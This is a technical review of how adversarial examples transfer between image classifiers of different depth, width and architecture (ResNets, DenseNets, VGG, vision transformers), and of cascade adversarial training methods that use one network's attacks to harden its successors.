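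Na and colleagues initialised every network in the group from the same briefly trained network, rather than from the usual random numbers. They had trained it for 10 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, about 4% as long as the main training run. Early training may already settle which features a network will rely on, so two networks that share only their initial random numbers might resemble each other less.

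Attacks transfer much more reliably still between networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. Mahmood and colleagues tested BiT (Big Transfer) networks, which are ResNets trained on a very large image dataset and then fine-tuned on a smaller one. Attacks on a 50-layer BiT fooled a separately trained copy on 100% of images on both CIFAR datasets. The copies probably started from the same published pre-trained parameters. If so, an attacker who knows which public model a company started from has a big advantage over one who knows only the architecture.

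Na and colleagues report no transfer accuracies for 110-layer networks with a shared initialization, so their results don't show how much of the drop in transfer at that depth sharing one would reverse. The high correlations suggest that it could reverse much of the drop, and Na and colleagues recommend a shared initialization for the source and successor in cascade training.

### Width

Mądry and colleagues claim that greater capacity reduces transfer. To test this, they compared clean, FGSM and PGD training on CIFAR-10, using both ordinary ResNets and versions with layers ten times wider. The wide network has roughly a hundred times as many weights, because the number of weights between two layers depends on the width of both. The attack was again seven-step PGD with a budget of 8 levels, transferred between independently initialized networks.

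Attacks transferred between two PGD-trained wide networks lowered the target's accuracy from 87.3% to 64.2%, a drop of 23.1 percentage points. Between two narrow ones, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 57.7%, a drop of 21.7 points. The drop is a better measure of the damage than accuracy under attack, which alone would suggest that the wide networks share fewer attacks, because the wide network was also more accurate on clean images. The table shows both measures for every combination of widths, with the source and target trained in the same way.

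| Training | Narrow source, narrow target | Narrow source, wide target | Wide source, narrow target | Wide source, wide target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 6.6% (−86.1 points) | 10.9% (−84.3) | 1.4% (−91.3) | 0.0% (−95.2) |
| FGSM images | 40.3% (−47.1) | 51.7% (−38.6) | 26.8% (−60.6) | 0.0% (−90.3) |
| PGD images | 57.7% (−21.7) | 72.1% (−15.2) | 65.2% (−14.2) | 64.2% (−23.1) |

Attacks transferred between PGD-trained networks lowered the narrow target's accuracy by 21.7 points and the wide target's by 23.1. The apparent benefit of width comes from higher clean accuracy. Transferred attacks did 67% as much damage as white-box attacks between narrow networks and slightly less, 62%, between wide ones.

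Attacks transferred better between undefended networks when both were wide. The effect was stronger between FGSM-trained networks, where the target's accuracy fell from 40.3% to zero. This is another problem for the degrees-of-freedom explanation, because the wide networks had far more parameters than the narrow ones, yet more attacks transferred between them.

The PGD row suggests that attacks transfer better between networks of the same width. These attacks lower the target's accuracy by over 21 points, compared with about 15 when the widths differ. A wider target therefore looks safer against a narrow source, but an attacker can remove that advantage by training a wide source. This fits with why Mądry and colleagues tested networks with the same general architecture: they expected these pairs to be the worst case for a defender.

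Their MNIST results are only slight evidence that width affects transfer. They compared networks whose two convolutional layers had 32 and 64 filters with networks that had 64 and 128. For undefended networks, doubling the filters only mildly increased accuracy on transferred attacks. FGSM training increased it much more and made the gradients less correlated. The loss on the target also began to rise later, and less steeply, as the image moved towards the adversarial example. They write in the main text that gradient correlation falls with capacity, but in their detailed account the clearest decline comes from the change in training.

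### Deep sources and deep targets

Mahmood and colleagues' ImageNet results can be used to compare deep sources and deep targets separately. They attacked each target with FGSM, PGD and the momentum method, kept the most successful result, and counted only images whose clean versions both the source and the target had classified correctly. The perturbation budget was 0.062 on a 0–1 pixel scale, or about 16 of 255 levels.

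Adversarial examples made on the 152-layer ResNet fooled four of the five networks from other groups slightly more often than those made on the 50-layer ResNet, by 1.9 to 3.3 points, and fooled the fifth slightly less often. The 152-layer ResNet also resisted attacks from all five networks slightly better than the 50-layer one, by 2.9 to 6.0 points. On CIFAR-10, however, attacks from other groups fooled the 164-layer ResNet slightly more often than the 56-layer one.

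These differences are small, and differences in accuracy could explain some of them. The 152-layer ImageNet network was 77.0% accurate on clean images and the 50-layer one 74.5%. Testing only on images that both source and target classify correctly removes the direct effect of mistakes on clean images. But a more accurate network may still classify the remaining images with a larger margin, which would make them harder to attack.

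Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared source depth on a larger scale in *Skip Connections Matter*. On ImageNet, they attacked the same undefended Inception v3 from eight undefended networks. Some were ResNets and others were DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers. The perturbation budget was 16 on the 0–255 scale.

| Source | Success with ordinary PGD | Success with the skip gradient method |
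|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.2% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 24.4% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6% | 44.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.7% | 57.4% |
| DenseNet-169 | 30.9% | 60.5% |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.0% | 65.5% |

With ordinary PGD, going from 18 to 101 layers made almost no difference. The deepest network of each family was the best source, but only by a few points. The modified attack in the last column made the differences much larger, and among networks with the same type of block, the deeper network was the better source. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 use a simpler type of block than the others, so ResNet-34's success against the 50- and 101-layer networks doesn't contradict this pattern.

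Na and colleagues found the opposite trend, but the two experiments measured different things. Wu and colleagues deepened only the source network, which was undefended, and attacked a network from another family, while Na and colleagues deepened a matched pair of defended networks. Wu and colleagues also ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which measures variation in the attack but not variation from retraining the source.

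### Why skip connections help the attacker

The modified attack uses the connections that carry a block's input around the block and add it to the output. If block i computes a function f_i of its input, then

$$z_i=z_{i-1}+f_i(z_{i-1}).$$

For a network with three blocks, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_0}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_3}\left(1+\frac{\partial f_3}{\partial z_2}\right)\left(1+\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial z_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial z_0}\right).$$

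Each 1 comes from a skip connection, and each derivative of f comes from the layers inside a block (the residual module). Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms, one for each route the gradient can take back through the network. At each block, the gradient either goes through the residual module or skips it.

Wu and colleagues first tested individual routes through the last three blocks of ResNet-18. An iterative attack that used all the modules fooled a VGG-19 on 52.52% of images. When the gradient skipped the last two residual modules, the rate rose to 62.10%.

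Their skip gradient method makes the same change less abruptly. It multiplies every residual derivative by a constant γ between 0 and 1:

$$\nabla_x L=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_n}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\gamma\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_{i-1}}\right)\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}.$$

The weight of a route through k residual modules is then multiplied by γᵏ. At γ = 0.5, the value in the table above, a route through three modules keeps one eighth of its original weight. The final perturbation is still at most 16 levels, and the attack takes no extra computation.

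This experiment is better evidence for the role of skip connections than a comparison between architectures would be, because it changes only the gradient, not the network. Although the gradient is less accurate for the source, the resulting perturbation works better on the target. This fits the view that iterative attacks otherwise overfit to details of one network, and that many of those details are in the residual modules.

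An attacker doesn't necessarily need a source with skip connections. VGG networks have none, and they were the best sources in an earlier comparison of 18 ImageNet networks.

### Architectural families

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, measured transfer between networks from seven families, with between 0.5 million and 144 million parameters. They attacked every network and tested the resulting adversarial examples on every other one, giving 306 pairs. Under untargeted iterative FGSM, transfer between different depths within the DenseNet, ResNet or VGG family was close to 100%, but transfer to other families was often much lower. Depth therefore made little difference to transfer between undefended networks in the same family.

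The VGG networks were exceptional in that attacks made on them transferred well to networks from every family under every attack method tested, including targeted attacks. Attacks in the other direction could be much weaker. For example, attacks made on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG-16.

Su and colleagues suggest that VGG's plain stack of convolutions contains elements common to the other designs, so attacks on it exploit fewer features specific to one design. This idea is hard to test with their networks because VGG-16 and VGG-19 are also shallower than most of the others, have the most parameters and are only 71% to 72% accurate on clean images. Being shallow and large isn't enough to make a network a good source, since AlexNet, with 8 layers and 60 million parameters, was a worse one.

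Other details could make the gap between families look larger or smaller. The clearest results used ε = 0.3, which is 76.5 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. This is far above the usual limit on ImageNet, so near-perfect transfer within a family is less impressive. The same family pattern appeared at ε = 0.1 and 0.2, although fewer attacks transferred. Some networks also differ in the image size they accept, so the researchers had to crop attacked images or add a white border before testing them, which may have weakened some attacks between families.

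Accuracy varies across the families as well. In white-box tests, Su and colleagues estimated the average largest pixel change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class as

$$\text{distortion}\approx\big(2.9\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy})+6.2\big)\times10^{-2}.$$

They fitted this formula to the networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness. It gives the change needed to fool a network as about 0.038 for AlexNet, which is 56.9% accurate, and 0.011 for NASNet, which is 82.7% accurate. A highly accurate target may therefore be easier to fool because it is more sensitive, not because it resembles the source. Within a family, deeper networks took slightly larger changes to fool, despite being more accurate, so this formula doesn't describe the effect of depth.

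### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Vision transformers (ViTs) differ more from these networks than the convolutional families differ from one another. A ViT uses attention to combine information from patches across the whole image. Mahmood and colleagues compared ViTs with ordinary ResNets and BiT networks. The table shows how often attacks from a smaller ImageNet network in each group fooled the larger network in every group.

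| Source | ViT-L target | BiT-152 target | ResNet-152 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 89.1% | 27.4% | 40.1% |
| BiT-50 | 8.4% | 24.9% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.8% | 24.4% | 86.7% |

Attacks transferred very well between the two ViTs and between the two ResNets, even though the models in each pair differ in depth (ViT-L has 24 layers and ViT-B has 12). Transfer between ViTs and ResNets was much lower, so Mahmood and colleagues conclude that attacks do not readily transfer between transformers and convolutional networks.

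The BiT results complicate that conclusion. A BiT is also a residual convolutional network, yet BiT-50 fooled ResNet-152 less than half as often as ViT-B did. Two convolutional sources fooled the same ResNet at very different rates, 86.7% and 18.7%. Few attacks transferred between BiT-50 and BiT-152, even though they belong to the same group. The BiTs and ViTs had been pre-trained on a larger dataset and the ResNets had not, so the figures mix the effects of architecture and training.

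Image size can matter as much as architecture. When Mahmood and colleagues used adversarial examples made on a ViT-L with 224-by-224-pixel inputs to attack a ViT-L with 512-by-512 inputs, the success rate was 64.5%. In the other direction, the rate was 43.4%. Transfer between ViT-B and ViT-L was about 90% in both directions when both used the smaller size. Resizing a perturbation can damage it, so low transfer between networks with different input sizes is weak evidence that they have learned different features.

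Transfer between ViTs and convolutional networks is also lopsided. ViT-B fooled ResNet-50 on 44.0% of images, while ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B on 23.8%. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found the same imbalance with one-step FGSM and linked it to the ViTs' weaker reliance on high-frequency patterns, such as fine texture. A convolutional network may respond to both fine and broad patterns. An attack on a ViT would then have to alter broad patterns that the convolutional network also uses, while an attack on the convolutional network could mainly alter texture that the ViT largely ignores. This resembles the explanation for why slightly robust networks make good sources.

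Low transfer might seem to offer a simple defence, which is to keep one network of each kind and choose between them at random for every image. Mahmood and colleagues tried this with ViT-L and BiT-152 on ImageNet. An attack computed only on ViT-L always fooled ViT-L but fooled BiT-152 just 26.3% of the time, so it would succeed on about 63% of images on average. An attacker with access to both networks can do much better by combining their gradients:

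$$G(x)=\sum_{k\in K}\alpha_k\nabla_x L_k+\sum_{v\in V}\alpha_v\,\phi_v\odot\nabla_x L_v.$$

K is the set of convolutional networks, V is the set of transformers, and each α is the weight given to one network. The map φ_v shows how strongly transformer v attends to each part of the image, and the attack multiplies v's gradient by this map pixel by pixel. The attack fooled the random pair on 91.8% of ImageNet images by taking many steps along the sign of G.

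So the two networks shared many adversarial examples, but an attack on only one usually failed to find them. A low transfer rate describes what one attack found, and doesn't show that two networks have no common weaknesses.

The pair held up better when the attacker lacked access to its parameters. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with all the training data could query the defence for labels and train a transformer as a substitute. The pair, here ViT-L and BiT-101, still classified 57% of attacked images correctly, 26.2 percentage points more than a single network. A separate attack that used up to 10,000 queries per image was also much less successful against the pair. Some of that improvement may come from the random choice between the two networks, which gives the attacker inconsistent replies, rather than from the difference in architecture.

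### Results with newer networks and attacks

Later attacks fool networks from other architecture families much more often than early ones did. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) improved attacks on ViTs by ignoring the gradients through the attention units and altering only some of the image patches at each step. Like the skip gradient method, this leaves out part of the source network's gradient to reduce overfitting. The attacks transferred between very different architectures, and the paper suggests that transformers and convolutional networks are more alike than people had supposed.

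Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) show in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* that the size of the gap depends strongly on the attack. They computed untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. The last four target models below are transformers, and GRA is a more recent gradient-based attack.

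| Target | Iterative FGSM | Momentum attack | GRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 36.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 33.6% | 53.4% | 83.5% |
| Inception v3 | 17.7% | 37.4% | 81.9% |
| ViT | 7.5% | 14.5% | 46.3% |
| PiT | 11.7% | 22.5% | 61.9% |
| Visformer | 14.4% | 26.2% | 72.9% |
| Swin | 15.7% | 28.1% | 70.9% |

The average success rate against the three convolutional targets was 2.4 times the average against the transformers under iterative FGSM, but only 1.3 times under GRA. The gap in percentage points, however, grew from 17 with iterative FGSM to 20 with GRA. GRA, the stronger attack, helped against every target, but a convolutional source still worked better against other convolutional networks than against transformers.

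Transfer rates also vary widely within each group. Iterative FGSM succeeded almost as rarely against Inception v3 as against Swin, but much more often against VGG-16. Among the transformers, GRA succeeded on 46.3% of images against the plain ViT and 72.9% against Visformer.

These error rates include mistakes on clean images, which can distort comparisons with less accurate targets. An adversarially trained network in the same benchmark had an error rate of 39.7% under iterative FGSM and 49.7% under GRA. Most of those mistakes probably reflect its lower accuracy on clean images, so the 39.7% rate doesn't mean that iterative FGSM transferred better to it than to VGG-16.

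Adversarial examples generated on a transformer can transfer to convolutional networks about as well as to other transformers. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports an attack that used a Swin transformer as the source and fooled ResNet-50 on 85.2% of images, VGG-16 on 90.1% and ViT-B on 85.4%. The attack was designed specifically for transformer sources, so this result doesn't show that ordinary attacks on Swin would transfer equally well.

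*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tested two networks, Mixer and ResMLP, that use neither convolution nor attention to combine image patches. Attacks from the transformers ViT-B and Swin succeeded significantly more often against them than attacks from convolutional sources, possibly because Mixer and ResMLP, like transformers, divide the image into patches.

When targets are strongly defended, training affects transfer more than whether they use convolution or attention. In one comparison from *RobustBlack*, every reported attack success rate was below 8% against two sizes of ConvNeXt (a convolutional design) and the attention-based Swin-B. The highest rates were 7.5% for the smaller ConvNeXt and 6.9% for Swin-B, so neither design had a clear advantage.

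Many current tests still rely on much older source networks. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) uses ResNet-50 and VGG-19 to attack 12 ImageNet networks, including three transformers and the three ensemble-trained networks that Tramèr and colleagues released in 2017. Using the same networks makes results comparable from year to year, but a defence can do well in these tests because its architecture differs from those of the two convolutional sources. An attacker could remove that advantage by choosing a source network with a more similar architecture.

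## How does a defended network make training attacks for its successor?

In 20-layer networks, iterative attacks computed on one defended network transfer well to another, so a trained defended network can supply attacks for training the next one. Na and colleagues built cascade adversarial training on this idea. They train a defended network, compute a large set of attacks on it, and then use those attacks in training a second network.

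### The procedure

On CIFAR-10, the method has four steps:

1. Train a network for 10 passes through the training data and save its parameters. These are the starting point for both of the networks that follow.
2. From that starting point, train the first network in full, using step_ll attacks computed on it as it learns.
3. Freeze the first network. Run iterative FGSM on it for every training image, once for each budget ε = 1, 2, …, 16 on the 0–255 scale, and store the altered images.
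4. Go back to the saved starting point and train the second network on clean images, stored images and fresh step_ll images computed on the second network itself.

The second network gets the first one's attack images and starts from the same parameters as the first did, but it does not get the first network's trained weights. It learns from the correct label stored with each image, not from the first network's outputs. The second network had only had the 10 passes of training beforehand, although *Simultaneous Adversarial Training* (2018) summarises the method as using one defended network's attacks to re-train another. An engineer could then use the second network as the source for a third, and *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades* (2018) works with longer sequences of models.

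The attack moves pixel values by one level per step, and the number of steps is again min(ε + 4, 1.25ε), which equals 1.25ε for ε up to 16. This gives 5 steps at ε = 4 and 20 at ε = 16, so the attack has little room to reverse earlier changes and still reach the limit. At ε = 16, a pixel value that moves one way for 18 steps and back for 2 ends exactly at the limit, and one that moves back for more steps ends short of it. At ε = 1, the attack has only about one step, so it is practically FGSM. Mądry and colleagues' attack has considerably more room, because its seven steps of two levels allow 14 levels of movement within a limit of 8. The stored attacks are therefore probably not the strongest that the first network could provide.

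Over all 16 budgets, the rule requires about 170 gradient computations per image, or 8.5 million for the 50,000 training images, and produces 800,000 stored images. Computing new iterative attacks on the network during its training, for 32 images in each of 94,000 batches, would take about 32 million gradient computations. *Obfuscated Gradients* likewise gives efficiency as the reason for using only one-step attacks on the second network. But sequential training requires training an extra network, which cancels most of the saving unless several successors share the stored images.

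### Which network should be the source?

In their main experiments, Na and colleagues used a source network with the same depth and initial parameters as its successors, because attacks transfer better between networks that start from the same parameters. They also trained the source with the penalty on differences between clean and attacked representations. They used one 110-layer source to generate attacks for two successors, one trained with the penalty and one without.

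In an early version of the paper, the source was instead a 20-layer penalised network with its own starting parameters, and Na and colleagues used its stored images to train both 20-layer and 110-layer successors. The two versions are comparable because the 110-layer penalised network without cascade training has identical results in both. The table shows the 110-layer successors' accuracy under white-box iterative FGSM.

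| Source of the stored attacks | Successor without penalty, ε = 2 / ε = 4 | Successor with penalty, ε = 2 / ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 layers, separate start | 69.9% / 35.2% | 69.9% / 45.9% |
| 110 layers, shared start | 69.3% / 33.4% | 73.5% / 42.5% |

Neither source is consistently better. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of two or three points mean little, but a large advantage for the deep source with the shared start would have been visible. Na and colleagues also tried two other 20-layer sources for their 20-layer successors, one of which shared the successors' starting parameters, and accuracy hardly changed. They base their advice to share a start on how well attacks transfer and how similar the perturbations are, but neither seems to predict very well how much a successor learns from the attacks.

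### One minibatch

The second network trains on batches of 128 images, 64 clean and 64 attacked. In the early version, 32 of the attacked images come from the store and 32 are fresh step_ll images. The budgets for the fresh images are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, restricted to the range 0 to 16, so about 70% of the budgets are below 8.

Training on CIFAR-10 normally takes a random 24-by-24 crop of each 32-by-32 image and flips some of the crops. A stored perturbation is computed for one particular crop, so Na and colleagues attacked only the central crop of each image and did not crop the resulting images again.

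With m images in the batch, k of them attacked, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m-k}L(x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k}L(x_i^{adv},y_i)\right)+\lambda_2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\|E_i^{adv}-E_i\big\|_2^2 .$$

The first part is the ordinary classification loss, in which λ sets how much an attacked image counts compared with a clean one. The second part is the penalty, where E is the network's internal representation of an image. Na and colleagues set λ = 0.3, so the fraction in front is

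$$\frac{1}{64+0.3\times 64}=\frac{1}{83.2}.$$

Each clean image has a weight of about 0.012, and each attacked image has a weight of about 0.0036. The 64 clean images make up 77% of the total weight in the first part, and the 32 stored attacks make up 11.5%.

Suppose the average loss is 0.2 on the clean images, 0.4 on the fresh one-step attacks and 1.5 on the stored attacks. The classification loss is then

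$$\frac{64(0.2)+0.3\,\big[32(0.4)+32(1.5)\big]}{83.2}=\frac{12.8+18.24}{83.2}\approx 0.373.$$

The stored attacks contribute about 0.173 of this, nearly half, despite their small weight. If the squared distance between clean and attacked representations averages 10, the penalty with λ₂ = 0.0001 adds 0.0001 × 64 × 10 = 0.064, bringing the total to about 0.437. The engineer then adjusts the second network's parameters to lower this total, leaving the first network and its stored images unchanged.

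### The embedding penalty

The representation E, or embedding, is taken just before the softmax, the final function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. The penalty requires an image and its attacked copy to give the same output and needs no label, whereas classification loss only compares each output with the label. Na and colleagues also tried the penalty on earlier layers, but it worked best at the end of the network.

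The penalty has two forms. The bidirectional form pulls the clean and attacked embeddings towards each other. The pivot form treats the clean embedding as correct and blocks the gradient through it, so the penalty pulls only on the attacked embedding. If the clean embedding were the number 3 and the attacked one were 1, both forms would give a penalty of 4, but the bidirectional form would push the 3 down and the 1 up, while the pivot form would only push the 1 up. In practice, the clean embedding still moves under the pivot form because the same parameters produce both embeddings.

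A network can also make the penalty small uselessly by giving all images nearly the same embedding. Something similar happened on MNIST, where Na and colleagues trained networks with two-dimensional embeddings so that they could plot them. The pivot form shortened the distance between clean and attacked images, but the whole plot also shrank, from a spread of roughly 40 in each direction for the undefended network to roughly 10. Part of the shorter distance is therefore a change of scale.

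On CIFAR-10, raising the weight λ₂ increased a 20-layer network's accuracy under iterative attacks but lowered its accuracy on clean images. Training diverged when λ₂ exceeded 0.3. Na and colleagues attribute this to the embeddings of different classes shrinking until they overlapped. They recommend a very high λ₂ only where strong attacks are likely.

The penalty and the cascade are separate ideas, although one paper introduced both. The penalty needs only attacked images paired with clean ones, not an earlier network. Na and colleagues also combined it with ensemble adversarial training. The cascade works without the penalty in the successor. The MNIST experiments test the penalty without a cascade. All the defended networks in those experiments trained on step_ll attacks computed on themselves, and the test budget was 76.5 levels (0.3 on the 0–1 scale).

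| Training of the 20-layer ResNet | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Images resisting Carlini–Wagner, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 99.6% | 10.3% | 0.0% | 0 |
| One-step attacks | 99.6% | 94.5% | 60.2% | 46 |
| One-step attacks, bidirectional penalty | 99.5% | 96.2% | 88.5% | 81 |
| One-step attacks, pivot penalty | 99.5% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 82 |

Accuracy under iterative FGSM rose from 60.2% to 88.9% with the pivot form, although the network had trained only on one-step attacks. The two forms did equally well. The iterative figures may somewhat overstate the network's robustness, because at this budget the rule for the number of steps gives ε + 4, or about 80 steps of one level to cover 76.5 levels, which leaves the attack almost no room to change direction. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which doesn't have that restriction, had to exceed the budget on 82 of 100 test images,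 up from 46. That is a large gain even for such a small sample.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty helped much less. Na and colleagues report in the workshop version that it raised a 20-layer network's accuracy under iterative FGSM from 9.8% to 11.3% at ε = 4. Against the iterative least-likely-class attack, average accuracy rose from 64.2% to 69.4%. That comparison covers 20 trained networks, and the gain is larger than the spread between them, so the effect is probably real. But applying the penalty to one-step attacks alone was not enough for colour images.

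### The case for using the predecessor's attacks

One reason to expect the stored attacks to help is that the second network can't weaken them, whereas Tramèr and colleagues showed that a network can learn to weaken its own one-step attacks.

Attacks from an undefended network would have the same advantage, so the case for a defended source depends on the other reason, resemblance. Na and colleagues found that iterative perturbations from defended networks resemble one another, so they expect the successor, which is also defended, to face attacks similar to its predecessor's. Training on the predecessor's attacks should therefore teach the successor to resist such attacks before anyone computes them on the successor itself.

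That argument has a gap. Iterative FGSM finds the weaknesses of the finished first network. The second network may learn to resist attacks on those but develop weaknesses of its own, which the stored images would not correct. When a network trains on iterative attacks against itself, the engineer recomputes the attacks as its weaknesses change. In a cascade, the engineer recomputes only the one-step attacks, which a network can learn to weaken.

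The early 20-layer experiments are a good test of this because Na and colleagues attacked the successors with examples from several sources, including the actual predecessor. These successors didn't share the predecessor's starting parameters. The table compares their accuracy under iterative FGSM at ε = 16 with and without the stored attacks in training.

| Source of the test attack | No penalty: one-step → cascade | Penalty: one-step → cascade |
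|---|---|---|
| The predecessor | 28.5% → 68.5% | 21.7% → 71.0% |
| Another one-step-trained network | 28.5% → 69.1% | 24.3% → 69.0% |
| An undefended network | 55.8% → 42.5% | 52.0% → 50.5% |
| Another successor of the same predecessor, without penalty | not tested → 51.3% | not tested → 50.3% |
| The target itself | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.0% → 9.7% |

The first two rows support Na and colleagues' reasoning. Training on the predecessor's stored attacks made the successors far more resistant to its attacks on new test images, so the successors hadn't simply memorised the stored ones. They became just as resistant to attacks from a second defended network that had supplied no training images. Defended networks seem to share enough weaknesses that one can supply training attacks in place of another.

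In the other rows, attacks from another successor did much more damage than attacks from the predecessor, even though both successors had trained on the same stored images. The two successors had probably acquired some of the same new weaknesses, which the predecessor's attacks didn't exploit. A white-box attack on the successor without the penalty still succeeded almost every time. At ε = 4 that network kept 18.9% accuracy, so the cascade gave some white-box protection, but far less than the network's resistance to the predecessor's attacks would suggest.

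The successor without the penalty also became 13 points more vulnerable to attacks from an undefended network. The stored attacks had replaced half of its one-step attacks, and perhaps that half would have helped protect it against attacks from this kind of source. With the penalty, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Successors show the same pattern at 110 layers, where their accuracy was 80.2% under attacks from a one-step-trained network and 67.4% under attacks from another successor. With the source and target groups swapped, the figures were 74.7% and 46.5%. In the workshop version, Na and colleagues say that cascade training breaks a "chicken and egg problem", in which defended networks make good sources for attacking other defended networks. These figures suggest that the problem has mostly moved to the next generation, since the successors are now the good sources.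 Na and colleagues suggest storing attacks from several networks, including undefended, defended and cascade-trained ones.

### Why accuracy on one-step attacks falls

Cascade training lowers accuracy on one-step attacks, sometimes by a lot. Of two 110-layer networks trained without the penalty, the one trained on its own step_ll images classified 95.2% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 16, and the cascade-trained one classified 66.7% correctly. The 95.2% is suspicious because the same network classified only 92.3% of clean images correctly.

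Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking and attributed it to the use of the true label in computing the attack. But Na and colleagues had trained their network on step_ll, which doesn't use the true label.

In their explanation, a defended network's loss starts to fall again once FGSM has moved the image by a few levels, so an FGSM image can be easier to classify than the clean one. Training on step_ll also produces this effect for FGSM, because the gradients at step_ll and FGSM images remain similar even at large perturbation budgets.

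The stored iterative attacks don't follow a single straight line, so a network can't deal with them by bending the loss along one direction. Na and colleagues conclude that adding them weakens label leaking, which would lower accuracy on one-step attacks. Halving the number of one-step attacks in each batch probably lowers it too. Tramèr and colleagues' Inception v3 also made more errors on its own one-step attacks when a third frozen source reduced the share of those attacks in its training.

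The fall from 95.2% to 66.7% means little loss of real protection, because an attacker with a budget of 16 levels could use iterative FGSM instead of FGSM. Iterative FGSM cut the one-step-trained network's accuracy to 9.2% with a budget of only 4.

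## What happens when the sequence is continued over several models?

In cascade adversarial training, the second network resists attacks generated from the first but has new weaknesses, so an engineer might add a third network, then a fourth. Deepak Vijaykeerthy, Anshuman Suri and colleagues tried a sequence of this length in *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades*. Unlike in Na and colleagues' method, each model inherits its predecessor's trained parameters and trains against a new type of attack.

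### Adversarial Model Cascades

The engineer starts with an undefended network and a list of attacks. Vijaykeerthy and colleagues used four, in this order:

- FGSM
- virtual adversarial perturbations, which move the image in the direction that most lowers the probability of the correct label
- elastic perturbations, which an optimiser finds while penalising a mixture of the L1 and L2 sizes of the change
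- PGD

At each stage, the engineer copies the current model and trains the copy on clean images and on images altered by the next attack. The engineer deploys only the last model, so the defence adds no computation to classifying images.

A model that trains only on the newest attack tends to lose its resistance to the earlier ones. To limit this, 80% of the altered images at each stage come from the new attack and 20% from all earlier attacks in equal shares. The loss is

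$$\alpha L(\theta,x,y)+(1-\alpha)\sum_i\lambda_i L(\theta,x_i^{adv},y),\qquad \sum_i\lambda_i=1,$$

where attack i produces the image x_i^adv and λ_i is its share. Out of 150 altered images in the fourth stage, 120 come from PGD and 10 from each of the other three attacks. Over the whole sequence, the models still see about 1.7 times as many FGSM images as PGD images, because FGSM appears in every stage.

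The method has two versions. In the first, the engineer computes the attacks on the model being trained. Each model starts from its predecessor's parameters and takes nothing else from it, so each stage is ordinary adversarial training from a better starting point. In the second, the engineer computes the attacks on a proxy, a separate network trained to imitate the model's answers. This version works only if attacks computed on the proxy also fool the model, and it is meant to protect against attackers who would train a proxy themselves.

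### What the cascade gains

The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 when the attacker has full access to the model. The cascade is the version trained on its own attacks.

| Training attacks | FGSM | Virtual | Elastic | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| FGSM only | 12.0% | 36.5% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Virtual only | 28.9% | 13.0% | 70.5% | 92.1% |
| Elastic only | 90.0% | 50.5% | 30.1% | 96.7% |
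| PGD only | 30.7% | 29.3% | 35.4% | 63.5% |
| Cascade of all four | 10.6% | 11.0% | 23.9% | 62.5% |

The cascade did better against every attack than the network trained specifically on that attack. Vijaykeerthy and colleagues report an average gain over these networks of 6.225 percentage points on MNIST, 5.075 on SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers) and 2.65 on CIFAR-10. Their detailed results give slightly different averages for MNIST (6.275) and SVHN (4.825).

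The averages make the gain look more useful than it is, because most of the improvement is against weaker attacks. An attacker with full access will choose the attack that works best, which on CIFAR-10 is PGD. The cascade's error under PGD was 62.5%, compared with 63.5% for the network trained on PGD alone, and a difference of one point could easily come from chance.

The comparison also lacks a network trained on all four attacks at once. Without it, the benefit of training in sequence can't be separated from the benefit of seeing more kinds of attack. An experiment without inherited parameters could have helped, but Vijaykeerthy and colleagues call its results "dismal" and give no numbers. That description is surprising, because the last model in such a sequence would start from the undefended network and train mostly on PGD, so it should resemble the PGD-only network in the table. They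 also report, without numbers, that training on weak attacks before strong ones worked better than the reverse.

A cascade trained without FGSM had an FGSM error of 24.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.6% when training included FGSM and 86.2% for the undefended network. This is a fairly easy test of generalisation to an unfamiliar attack, since PGD is essentially FGSM repeated in small steps.

### Stronger attacks and proxy attacks

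Vijaykeerthy and colleagues then strengthened the PGD attack by doubling both the number of steps and the perturbation budget, and the cascade's error rose to 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98.8% on MNIST. On the 0–1 scale, the budget went from 0.1 to 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.3 to 0.6 on MNIST. At 0.6, an attacker can turn every MNIST image into the same uniform grey, because no pixel is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. No classifier could do well against the best attack at that budget, so the MNIST result doesn't show a weakness specific to the cascade.

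The elastic attack is more informative because it has no fixed perturbation budget to double. Doubling only its search effort raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 23.9% to 93.9%. The original attack ran for only five iterations. A longer search may settle on larger perturbations, so this isn't a clean test either, but it suggests that the error rates in the table are low in large part because the attacks stopped early.

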